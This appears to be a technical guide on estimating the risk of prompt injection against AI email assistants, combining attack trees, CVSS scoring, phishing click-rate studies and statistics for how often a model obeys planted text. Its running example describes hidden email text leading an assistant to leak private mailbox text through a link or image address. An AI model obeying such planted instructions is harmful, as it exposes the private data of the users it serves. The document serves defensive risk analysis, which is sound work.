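Taking the maximum is right when the attacker has to choose one route for each target, or when a defender wants to know which route to close first. If the attacker tries every route on the same target and the routes succeed or fail independently, the longer formula is the right one. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) gives an example in which a thief wants a PIN. Stealing the notebook that contains it works 7% of the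 time. A cryptographic attack needs two steps, with chances of 95% and 1%, so it works 0.95% of the time. Taking the maximum gives 7%, while a thief who tried both routes would succeed about 7.9% of the time.

The attacker has to pay for every step along a path, so the costs add up. Suppose the attacker in the running example spends $1,500 worth of time on the planted text and $500 on sending the emails. The attack costs $2,000, or $4 for each of its 500 victims. The attacker pays this in advance, including for the 999,500 emails that fail.

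Some quantities can't be calculated upward through the tree. Mauw and Oostdijk give the example of the cost of defending against every attack, where the rules that seem natural can produce different totals for equivalent trees. Those rules take the minimum at each AND node, because blocking the cheapest step stops an attack, and add at each OR node, because every attack must be stopped. Equivalent trees are sure to get the same result only if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, just as 2 × (3 + 4) equals 2 × 3 + 2 × 4.

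### A second route, and the steps it shares

Suppose the planted text makes the model add both the link and an image to its answer, and the image's address contains the same private text. The current version of the app blocks outside images, but 20% of the people who receive the answer still use an old version that loads them automatically.

```
GOAL: private text from the mailbox reaches the attacker
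└─ SAND
   ├─ the mail system delivers the message          0.5
   ├─ the user asks for a summary of the inbox      0.2
   ├─ the model obeys and shows link and image      0.05
   └─ OR
      ├─ the user clicks the link                   0.1
      └─ the app loads the image by itself          0.2
```

If clicking and having the old app are independent, the OR node has a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The whole attack then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.0014, which means 1,400 victims instead of 500. If the planted text could produce either a link or an image, but not both, the attacker would choose the image and have 1,000 victims.

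Another analyst might draw two complete chains under the goal, one ending in the click and one in the image, each with its own copy of the first three steps. The two trees are equivalent by Mauw and Oostdijk's definition. The link chain has a probability of 0.0005 and the image chain 0.001, and combining them gives:

1 − 0.9995 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0015

That is about 1,500 victims, which is 100 too many. The formula assumes that the two chains are independent, but they succeed and fail together at every step they share. Of the 5,000 people whose assistant obeys, about 100 both click the link and have an app that loads the image, and the second tree counts almost all of them twice.

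The error is small here because most people neither click nor have the old app. If everyone clicked and every app loaded the image, the second tree would give a count of almost 10,000 victims, even though the model obeyed for only 5,000 people.

Shared steps also cause errors in cost calculations. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues describe an attack that requires two subgoals. The attacker can achieve the first with step A, which costs 3, or step B, which costs 2, and the second with step B or step C, which costs 4. The cheapest attack is to do B once, for 2. Calculating from the bottom of the tree upward gives 4, because B is the cheapest choice for each subgoal and the calculation counts its cost twice.

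They also prove that finding the smallest successful attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. Their method converts the tree into a binary decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions about which steps succeed. When an attack on an email assistant has half a dozen steps, the analyst can usually avoid the problem by placing the shared steps above the point where the routes divide, as in the first version of the tree.

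Counting a step twice doesn't change the result if the calculation uses only maximums and minimums, as when an analyst looks for the lowest skill level an attacker needs. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple calculation is correct in such cases.

### When one step changes the odds of the next

A rater is more likely to have the click rate for users in general than the rate for users who have just seen the link, and using the general rate can cause a large error.

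Suppose 10% of all account holders would click such a link. That average could conceal two groups. If the 20% who ask their assistant for summaries would click 30% of the time, and everyone else 5% of the time, the average is still 10%:

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1

But only people who ask for a summary see the link, so the correct click rate is 0.3. Without the image route, the attack's probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.0015. That gives 1,500 victims, three times as many as with the general figure.

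This kind of dependence seems plausible, since people who let an assistant read their mail may also trust the links it shows them. The correlation could instead be negative if the people who use assistants most are quicker to notice a strange link. Other steps can also depend on each other. For example, rewording the planted text to get past a mail filter may raise the delivery rate but make the model less likely to follow the text.

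When an attack has only a few steps, the analyst can account for the dependence between them by asking at each leaf who is still in the attack at that point. Larger trees may need a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, describes how to convert a tree into such a network, with one event for each node. The analyst could then add an event that wasn't in the tree, such as "this user trusts the assistant", and connect it to both the summary request and the click. The network makes the dependence explicit, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

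All of this concerns dependence between the steps for one user. Failures that affect every user at once, such as a model update that stops the planted text from working, mainly change how much the number of victims could differ from the average.

### Attaching defences

In *Attack–Defense Trees*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012) extended the method so that an analyst can attach a defence to any attack step, and a further attack to that defence. In one of their examples, attackers guess passwords by trying dictionary words, so the company requires stronger passwords. Employees then write these on sticky notes, which attackers can look for.

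In the running example, each defence lowers the probability of the step it protects. How much this helps depends on where that step is in the tree.

| Defence | Victims, link only | Victims, link and image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 1,400 |
| A warning that prevents half the clicks | 250 | 1,200 |
| A forced update that blocks the image for everyone | 500 | 500 |
| Training that halves how often the model obeys | 250 | 700 |

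The warning halves the number of victims when the link is the only route, but cuts it by only a seventh when the image route is also open. Training the model halves the number in both cases, because both routes depend on the model obeying the attacker. A team that tested the warning against the link alone would conclude that it works as well as the training.

The attacker may also respond to the defence. For example, the planted text could make the assistant tell the user to expect a warning and ignore it. The analyst would draw this as a new attack attached to the defence, and would then need to re-estimate the 50% reduction.

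### CVSS scores on the leaves

All these calculations need probabilities, and a team still designing a product may not have any. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, use CVSS values instead. Their case study is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls on outside tools such as translators. They draw an attack tree for each of three attacker's goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and cutting off access to those records.

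Each path in a tree has two parts. The preconditions are alternative ways for the attacker to get into position, and the execution step is the attack itself. The method then works as follows:

1. **Leaves.** For each step, the analyst finds a comparable published flaw and uses its metrics to calculate the exploitability part of the CVSS score. A higher value means an easier step.
2. **OR nodes.** The node gets the maximum of the values below it, because the attacker will choose the easiest option.
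3. **AND and SAND nodes.** The node gets the minimum, because the hardest step determines how hard the whole path is.
4. **Complexity.** If most of the preconditions have Low attack complexity, the execution step gets Low as well. Otherwise, including when there is a tie, it gets High.
5. **Impact.** The analyst adds the impact part of the score once, at the goal.

Adding impact only at the goal is sensible because the impact of a step depends on the goal it leads to. The same stolen login can lead to a leak or to a dangerous change in treatment. Scoring impact at every step would also count the same harm several times.

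For prompt injection aimed at medical procedures, the five preconditions score from 2.07 for a stolen access key to 3.89 for malicious software on the user's computer. The precondition step takes the maximum, 3.89. Four of the five preconditions have Low complexity, so the execution step keeps Low complexity and also scores 3.89. The minimum of the two steps is therefore 3.89, and adding an impact of 3.60 gives an overall score of 7.5.

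Of the 15 branches in the three trees, 13 score 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting a web session, at 5.9, and flooding the assistant with prompts, at 6.5. The path scores vary as little as the CVSS scores Mansour Bahar and Wazan studied, although Nagaraja and Bahsi suggest that scoring whole paths would overcome that lack of variation. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the similar scores to choosing attacks that work over a network and to giving every goal one High impact. In their view, the scores are more useful for comparing defences, and the tree shows differences that are not reflected in the scores.

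They compare several sets of defences for the prompt-injection path, with a cost level from 1 to 4 for each control.

| Defences | Score | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | – |
| Tie user sessions to known devices | 6.5 | 3 |
| Strengthen all five preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean and separate the model's inputs | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Strengthen all five and require human approval for high-impact actions | 5.3 | 2–4 |

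The last set adds a person who must approve high-impact actions, but the score doesn't change. Approval lowers the exploitability of the execution step from 2.22 to 1.62, but the preconditions are already at 1.62, so the minimum stays the same. Nagaraja and Bahsi present this as an advantage, because it stops a team from paying twice for the same reduction. They still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact actions. But if the approver caught nine out of ten attacks, patients would suffer a tenth of the harm, and a hospital that chose defences by score would have no reason to hire that person.

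### Testing the minimum rule

The running example shows the same problem with smaller numbers. If the rater treats every step as low-complexity, this method gives the two user actions an exploitability of 2.84 each and the other steps 3.89. The minimum is 2.84, and the attack scores 6.5, the same as in ordinary CVSS. If the user had to click twice, with a 10% chance each time, only 1% of the people who see the link would complete both clicks, and the number of victims would fall from 500 to 50. The minimum would still be 2.84 and the score still 6.5, even with ten clicks.

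The minimum is an upper limit on the chance of success, but it can be far above the true chance. In the running example, the lowest of the four probabilities is 0.05. If that were the chance of the whole attack, a million emails would produce 50,000 victims, a hundred times the correct figure. The minimum equals the product only when every other step is certain to succeed.

The rule makes sense for difficulty. An attacker with the skill for the hardest step can manage the easier ones too, so the hardest step determines the skill needed for the path. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that this calculation is safe when branches share steps. It therefore suits the healthcare trees, where all seven ways of cutting off access to records depend on the same preconditions. But Nagaraja and Bahsi use exploitability as an estimate of likelihood, and likelihood falls with every extra step that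 might fail.

The majority rule for complexity is harder to defend. Nagaraja and Bahsi resolve ties as High and call this conservative, but High complexity lowers a CVSS score, and a cautious rater would normally want uncertainty to raise it. One of their worked examples has two preconditions, one Low and one High. They describe the majority as "tie-free", although it is a tie, and set the execution step to High, which gives a score of 5.7. Resolving the tie as Low would give 6.4.

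The rule can also lower the exploitability score because of a defence that the attacker can avoid. In another of their examples, both preconditions start with Low complexity and the defender strengthens one of them. The resulting tie gives the execution step High complexity, and its exploitability falls from 2.84 to 1.62, even though the attacker can still use the other precondition, which is no harder than it was. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that a foothold that is harder to get usually leaves the attacker with less room to act. That may hold for an attacker who uses the strengthened route, but one who uses the other has as much room as before.

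The rule counts preconditions, so the result also depends on how the analyst lists them. Splitting "malicious software on the user's computer" into separate entries for laptops and phones adds a vote for Low without changing the attacker's options. Two analysts with equivalent trees could therefore get different scores, which Mauw and Oostdijk's conditions are meant to prevent.

Even so, Nagaraja and Bahsi have a good reason for avoiding probabilities. They designed the method for the early stages of development, when there are no user clicks to count and perhaps no model to test. A made-up 10% would look more precise than it was. Published flaws at least come with metrics that other people have chosen and can check, and the tree shows which part of a path is currently hardest for the attacker. That may be enough to decide where to put the first defence in an unfinished product. Once a working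 version exists, the team can keep the same tree and replace the CVSS values with measured probabilities, starting with how often the model follows the attacker's instructions.

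## Estimating how often users cooperate

Two of the four probabilities in the running example describe the user, who has a 0.2 chance of asking for a summary and a 0.1 chance of clicking the link. These estimates need different evidence. Asking for a summary is ordinary use, so its rate depends on how people use the product. Clicking the link is something the attacker asks the user to do, and the nearest measured rates come from experiments with phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a link or giving something away.

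### Counting ordinary use

A company that runs an email assistant can calculate the first rate from its own logs. It counts the accounts that asked for an inbox summary while the planted email was still recent enough to appear in one, then divides by the number of accounts that received the email. Phishing studies don't help estimate this rate because they measure how often people are deceived, and asking for a summary doesn't involve being deceived.

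The count has to cover the whole period the rater cares about. Suppose 3% of account holders ask for a summary on any given day. If each day's 3% were a fresh random group, 1 − 0.97⁷ = 19% of account holders would ask at least once in a week, which is close to the running example's 0.2. If the same people asked every day, the weekly figure would still be 3%. Real usage is somewhere in between, so the weekly figure can't be calculated from a daily average alone.

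It is also easy to calculate the rate over the wrong group of accounts. A vendor might know that 60% of its assistant's users ask for a summary each week. If only a third of the mailboxes have the assistant switched on, the rate among all the accounts the attacker emails is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. If the attacker could identify the assistant's users and email only them, the rate would be 60%, and the running example would have 1,500 victims instead of 500.

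A change to the product can remove the step. If the mail app began to summarise new messages automatically for every user, the 0.2 would become 1 and the number of victims would rise to 2,500, with no change to the flaw or the attack.

Vendors sometimes publish usage figures. Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software, normally asks permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions at the time started in a mode that skips those requests. In those sessions, an attack that would normally need the user to approve a command needs no approval. A rater without such data has to assume a rate and label it as an assumption.

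### Phishing tests at work

The best evidence on how often users take requested actions comes from simulated phishing, in which an employer sends its staff fake phishing emails and records who clicks. The staff usually know that tests happen, but not when.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a randomised trial of four kinds of anti-phishing training at UC San Diego Health. Its 19,789 employees received one test email a month for eight months, drawn from a set of ten. Trained staff clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often on average than staff given no training. In the median campaign, about 10% of recipients clicked. The hospital had set its mail system to let the test emails through, so this rate applies to delivered emails. That suits the running example, where delivery is a separate step.

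*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021), a longer study from ETH Zurich, covered 14,733 employees of a company in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent each employee eight test emails over 15 months. The third of participants who saw no warning banners clicked 3,964 times on roughly 39,000 emails, or about 10%. The overall rate of 5.67% is much lower than the hospital's, but it includes the two-thirds of participants who saw a warning banner above each test email.

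*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested 12,511 employees at a US financial technology firm with one email each, and 10.4% clicked. So three large employers in different industries got nearly the same result. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because each average depends on which emails the employer chose to send.

Older and smaller experiments gave higher rates. Sommestad and Karlzén (2019), in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*, combined 145 measurements from the research literature and found that people did what the email asked 21% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 19% to 24%, is for the average across experiments and is a poor guide to the rate for any particular email. They estimate that chance accounts for less than 1% of the variation between results, and that the rest comes from differences in the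 emails, the people and the circumstances. Many of the experiments took place at universities, where the average was 23%, compared with 18% elsewhere.

### Tests of AI-written phishing

The highest well-known figure comes from Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular target. Their software searched the web for information about each person, and a language model used it to write a personal email. They divided 101 volunteers into four groups:

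| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | 56% |

A rater should be careful about reusing the 54%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The volunteers came mostly from universities, had signed up for a small reward, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails, which gave them less reason to be suspicious of one. The human experts also got 54% by sending a single email to their whole group, so the result doesn't show that writing a separate email for each person raised the rate.

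A follow-up, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), had a very different result. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. The emails weren't tailored to each person, and 12 of them (4.5%) led to a click. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

Eight of the 91 emails written by Meta's models succeeded, and none of the 33 written by OpenAI's GPT did. The GPT result is limited evidence of safety, because even with a true click rate of 9%, about one in twenty tests of 33 emails would produce no clicks.

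AI authorship therefore doesn't determine how often users cooperate. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* supports this with a much larger sample. In that 2024 experiment on roughly 9,000 university employees, AI-written emails posing as internal messages worked at least as well as ones by professional writers. The two Heiding studies differ in who received the emails, what they expected and how closely the message fitted them, so a rater has to match those conditions to the attack being rated.

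### How much depends on the lure

The lure is the story an email tells to get the reader to act. At UC San Diego Health, it made far more difference than training did:

| Lure | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.8% |
| Problem with a login account | 1.9% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.0% |
| Building evacuation | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 18.6% |
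| Dress code | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 30.8% |

The same workforce was 17 times as likely to click on the most successful lure as on the least successful. Results differed even between the lures about benefits enrolment and vacation policy, which are both staff benefits. Slides from NIST show an even wider range across its exercises, from 3.2% to 49.3%.

Heiding and Lermen point out that an attacker can easily test several lures on a small group and send the best one to everyone else. The average click rate across lures therefore underestimates the rate for the lure most people receive.

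The NIST Phish Scale is a method for judging, before a phishing email is sent, how hard it will be to detect. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) sets out two scores. The rater first counts cues, which are features that might show that the email is phishing. There are 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a link whose text hides its real address, a missing logo, a generic greeting and time pressure. Every occurrence counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. Up to 8 cues is "few", 9 to 14 is "some" and 15 or more is "many".

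The other score is premise alignment, which measures how well the story fits the recipient's work. The rater gives each of five elements an even number from 0 to 8:

1. How closely the email mimics a workplace process.
2. How relevant it is to the recipient's job.
3. How well it fits current events.
4. How much it makes the recipient worry about *not* clicking.
5. How much training or warning the recipient has had about such emails.

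Premise alignment = (1) + (2) + (3) + (4) − (5)

A result of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong. A table then combines the two scores into a rating of how hard the email is to detect:

| Cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
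| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Rozema and Davis tested the scale on 12,511 employees. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The scale put the lures in the right order, but click rates varied much less than at UC San Diego Health. It is therefore better for deciding whether a lure belongs near the top or the bottom of a range than for estimating a click rate.

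The link in the running example would count as hard to detect. The assistant writes the summary in its usual clean style, so it has no spelling mistakes, odd sender addresses or missing logos. Perhaps two cues remain, which are that the link's text hides its address and that the link imitates a normal part of the user's work. For premise alignment, a rater might score the first four elements 6, 4, 2 and 2, then subtract 2 for training, which gives 12, or medium. Few cues and medium alignment make the lure "very difficult" to detect, and even with weak alignment it would be "moderately difficult".

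That probably reflects a limit of the scale as much as a strength of the attack. Half of the method is counting mistakes, and an assistant's summary will nearly always have few. Rozema and Davis have a similar doubt about AI-written phishing in general, since it lacks the traditional flaws that the scale counts.

### Clicks per message, per person and per campaign

Two figures from the same experiment can differ by a factor of six because they answer different questions.

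| What the figure counts | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that led to a click | 5.67% | 12.7% |
| Emails that led to a dangerous action | 4.14% | Not measured |
| People who clicked at least once | 32.1% in 15 months | 56% in eight months |
| People who took a dangerous action at least once | 25.4% in 15 months | Not measured |

The 12.7% is an average over all the emails in the hospital trial, calculated from the results for each lure. Dangerous actions included entering a password on a fake website and allowing a malicious attachment to run code.

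The per-person figures are high because people had many chances to make a mistake. If each of the eight emails a person received in the ETH Zurich study had an independent 5.67% chance of getting a click, 1 − 0.9433⁸ = 37% of people would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was lower, at 32%, because some people clicked repeatedly. A rater who used 32% as the chance that someone clicks on one email would overestimate that chance by a factor of almost six.

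"Per campaign" is ambiguous too. It can mean the share of recipients who click in one campaign, such as the hospital's median of 10%. It can also mean the chance that at least one recipient clicks, which is nearly 100% when 100 people receive an email with a 10% click rate. The second figure is the right one when an attacker needs only one employee's password to get into a company. In the running example, each click exposes only one person's text, so the rater needs the share of recipients who click.

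Phishing click rates can also bias an estimate in the opposite direction, making it too low. Dawkins and Jacobs define the click rate as clicks divided by the number of people the employer *sent* the email to, including those who never opened it. The running example's 0.1 applies to people who have just asked for a summary and are presumably reading it. If only half of the employees had opened a test email, a 10% click rate would mean that 20% of its readers clicked. Few experiments allow this correction, since only five of the 48 papers in the meta-analysis checked whether people had read the email.

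Clicking a link and entering a password are also different actions, though their rates are closer than one might expect. In the ETH Zurich study, there were 73 dangerous actions for every 100 clicks. The true proportion is lower because, for three of the eight emails, the company couldn't tell when someone merely opened an attachment and recorded a click only if the person also took the dangerous action. Sommestad and Karlzén report averages of 24% for clicking a link, 21% for giving a password and 2% for running a program, though these come from different sets of experiments. The running example needs only the click. The false-warning attack on Gemini depends on a phone call, so a link's click rate would be a poor estimate of how often users would make the call.

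### Warnings and approval prompts

In the ETH Zurich study, a short banner warning that the email looked suspicious cut the click rate from about 10% to 3.6%. A longer banner that listed the reasons for suspicion cut it to 3.3%, which was not a significant improvement on the short one. If a warning next to the link had the same effect in the running example, the number of victims would fall from 500 to 180.

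A real warning would probably help less than this banner, which the company attached to every test email in those groups. A real filter can only warn about attacks it recognises, and it will miss some. Sommestad and Karlzén found a similar benefit for browser extensions that warn of phishing, which cut the risk to 0.3 times its previous level, but that result comes from only 55 people. They also describe an experiment in which a company's chief security officer emailed staff telling them to ignore the phishing email, but many clicked anyway, possibly out of curiosity.

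Approval prompts protect users much less when people see them all day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve many commands stop paying close attention to them. According to the company's usage data from 2026, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are harmless and approving them is correct, so this figure isn't an attack success rate.

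To find out how people respond to a harmful permission prompt, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to a signal the more often they see it.

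The experiment has weaknesses. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, and some may have approved a bad command because it couldn't damage anything of their own. Anthropic also published the result to support a change that replaces most prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the refusal rate would have to be several times higher for the prompt to count as strong protection.

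Attacks through an approval prompt or an emailed link each need one click from the user, but about 86% of people gave the dangerous approval, while about 10% click on a typical phishing link. This difference is understandable because people can ignore an email, but they have to answer a prompt before their work can continue, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Most of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read a request more carefully if it is rare and concerns something they care about. A developer who wants an approval step to stop attacks should therefore use it sparingly.

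### From emails to assistants

A link in an assistant's summary will probably fool more people than one in a phishing email, because the user asked for the summary and sees no stranger's name that might arouse suspicion. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, 72% of people fell for an email that seemed to come from someone they knew, against 16% when it came from a stranger. The attacker's story may also fit the user's situation. Sommestad and Karlzén describe another experiment in which people found a fake notice about a missed call more believable if they really had missed one. The genuine messages around a link in an inbox summary could make it more believable in the same way.

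The experiment with 72% and 16% is a better guide to the effect of trust than Sommestad and Karlzén's average across all their experiments, because it compared senders directly. In that average, people were less likely to fall for emails from a trusted sender (20%) than from a stranger (36%). Sommestad and Karlzén call this result counter-intuitive and suggest that differences between the studies may explain it.

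There are also reasons to expect the link to do worse. People ask for a summary to avoid opening things, so they may see no reason to click once they have one. The most successful lures at UC San Diego Health concerned the employer's own rules on vacation and dress, which an attacker who emails a million strangers can't easily imitate. An odd request in the middle of a task may also stand out. The hospital's staff clicked on fewer than 2% of the emails about passwords and login problems, probably because they had learned to distrust them. Users might be as suspicious of an assistant that suddenly asked them to log in again.

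Experiments on people who use AI agents can help, but they tend to measure something slightly different. Anthropic's test comes closest because it planted a harmful request in a working session, but it concerned commands and the participants were professionals. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment on manipulative interfaces, such as web pages designed to push people into choices they didn't intend. Each participant did eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, an AI agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. That design can show whether a human overseer catches manipulation, but the manipulation comes from the website, not from an agent working for an attacker.

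*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that didn't show. An earlier study of 12 people by the same researchers found that users often fail to oversee an agent properly without realising it. These experiments concern mistakes rather than deceptions such as an attacker's link, but they give a rater reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they would notice a suspicious link, because people who miss things don't know they have missed them.

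### Choosing a low, middle and high value

With evidence this indirect, a single click rate would look far more certain than it is. A rater can choose three values instead. The low and high values should be ones the rater would be surprised to see reality fall outside, although neither has to be the most extreme value possible. Applied to the running example, the procedure is:

1. **State exactly what the rate counts.** Here it is the share of people who click at least once within the period, among those whose assistant has shown them the link.
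2. **Take the middle value from the closest large experiments.** The three workplace studies all gave about 10% for emails without a warning, so the middle value is 0.1.
3. **Take the low and high values from the spread between lures.** The range at UC San Diego Health was 1.8% to 30.8%, which rounds to 0.02 and 0.3.
4. **List the differences between the experiments and the attack.** Change a value only if there is evidence for the size of the change.
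5. **Compare the high value with how often people do what an honest message asks.** Sommestad and Karlzén mention a genuine informational email whose link 40% of recipients clicked, so 0.3 is high but believable.

Using a confidence interval in the third step would be a mistake. The meta-analysis interval of 19% to 24% would give 950 to 1,200 victims, and the results of all three large workplace studies fall outside that range.

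The fourth step takes the most judgement. Nearly everyone who asks for a summary will read it, and users may trust their assistant, which raises the rate. But the summary also leaves people with less reason to click, and the attacker can't tailor the story to each workplace, which lowers it. Nobody has measured these effects for this attack, and they could easily cancel out, so the middle value stays at 0.1.

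| | Click rate | Probability for the whole attack | Victims per million emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| Middle | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 500 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.0015 | 1,500 |

The high estimate is 15 times the low one, even though the other three probabilities are the same in both. Click rates differ by multiples, so it makes more sense to ask how many times larger or smaller the true rate might be. The high value is three times the middle one, and the low value is a fifth of it, which puts the middle value below the halfway point of 0.16.

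These values would change for other attacks. If the attacker has had time to test many versions of the link, 0.3 may be a better middle value than 0.1. If the planted text can make the assistant tailor its story to each user's messages, the 54% for spear phishing becomes relevant, and a high value of 0.5 would be reasonable.

For an approval prompt during a long task, the middle value could be Anthropic's 0.86. The high value could be 0.95, for people who have already answered dozens of prompts, and the low value 0.6, for users who read the prompt as carefully as they read a plan. If the running example needed such an approval instead of a click, it would have 3,000 to 4,750 victims, with a middle estimate of 4,300.

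A vendor can narrow the range of 0.02 to 0.3 by running its own test. It could recruit people who agree to take part in a study of the assistant, add a harmless link to some of their summaries, count the clicks and explain the test afterwards. With 400 participants and a true click rate of 10%, the measured rate would usually be within three percentage points of the true rate. That would narrow the range to about 0.07 to 0.13 for that link, though a more persuasive link could get more clicks.

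## Estimating how often the model obeys the planted text

The running example also assumes that the model follows the hidden instructions 5% of the time when it summarises an inbox containing the email. If the other three probabilities stay the same, each additional percentage point adds 100 victims per million emails.

### A flaw that works only some of the time

The same planted email can work on one run and fail on the next because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The other messages in the inbox and the wording of the user's request also affect whether it works.

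The rate can change suddenly, because the vendor can replace the model without changing anything the user sees. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document for a family of models, includes results for a set of known attacks planted in data from connected services. GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of them and its successor, GPT-5.2, resisted 97.1%, so the failure rate fell from 35.1% to 2.9%, a factor of 12. The same drop in the running example would reduce the number of victims from 500 to about 40.

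A model's name may not identify which version somebody tested. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, a month after its release, and kept the name.

### Measuring the rate

A tester for the running example could proceed as follows:

1. Record the exact model version, the developer's instructions, the connected tools and which defences are switched on, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Decide what counts as success. Here the summary must show a link to the attacker's server with private text in its address. A summary that only mentions the hidden instructions is a failure.
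3. Use many test mailboxes with different contents, and vary how the user asks for the summary. Running the test 400 times in one mailbox would give a precise rate for that mailbox and say little about a million others.
4. Check the counting. If the software that judges the runs wrongly marks 1% of failures as successes, a model that never obeys will seem to obey 1% of the time.
5. Report the number of runs and successes, with an interval.

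The Wilson interval is a standard choice because it works reasonably well for low rates. If p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Successes | 95% interval for the rate | Victims per million emails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 2.2% to 11.2% | 220 to 1,120 |
| 20 of 400 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 330 to 760 |
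| 100 of 2,000 | 4.1% to 6.0% | 410 to 600 |

The observed rate is 5% in all three tests, but with 100 runs the upper end of the interval is five times the lower end. Four hundred runs seems a sensible minimum to support the 0.05 used in the running example.

A test with no successes also leaves room for a rate above zero. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance is 5%:

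(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If the model resists all 300 attempts in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In the running example, that rate would mean 100 victims per million emails. If an attacker got the text in front of assistants 10 million times, the assistants could obey it 100,000 times. Lowering the upper limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 attempts with no successful attack.

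### One planted text or many

These intervals assume that the runs are independent. This is reasonable if each run uses the same text in a new mailbox, but not if the tester writes 20 different texts and tries each one 20 times.

Suppose 20 of those 400 runs succeed. Every text might work about 5% of the time, or one text might work every time and the other 19 never. The average is the same, but in the second case the tester has learned that one text in 20 works, and the interval for 1 of 20 is 0.9% to 24%. The attacker would also send only the text that works, which would give the running example 10,000 victims.

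Most tests will fall between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per text and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same text. With 20 runs per text and a correlation of 0.3, 400 runs give about as much information as 60 independent ones. The interval for a 5% rate then widens to roughly 2% to 14%.

The tester should therefore report a rate for each text as well as the average. But the best text's rate is likely to be too high, because luck helps decide which text comes out best. If all 20 texts had a true rate of 5%, there would be an almost 80% chance that at least one succeeded three or more times in 20 runs, an apparent rate of 15% or higher. Running the best text again in fresh mailboxes removes this bias.

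### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success within k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the running example's 0.05, the probability of at least one success is 40% within ten attempts and 99.4% within 100. The 0.05 assumes that each user's assistant reads the email only once. If a user asks for three summaries while the email is still in the inbox, the probability that the assistant shows the link at least once rises to 14%.

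The formula can be badly inaccurate when attempts are not independent. Suppose one planted text has a 5% chance of working on every run in every mailbox, while another always works in one mailbox in 20 and never works in the rest. A single attempt succeeds 5% of the time with either text. After ten attempts on each mailbox, the first text will have worked in about 40% of mailboxes and the second in only 5%.

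SuperAlign, a website on AI security, reproduces Anthropic's figures for attacks on an older Claude model while it operated a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after only 20 attempts, so some situations evidently resisted almost everything the attacker tried.

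Dependence between attempts can also make the formula's answer too low. An attacker who learns from each failure will have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

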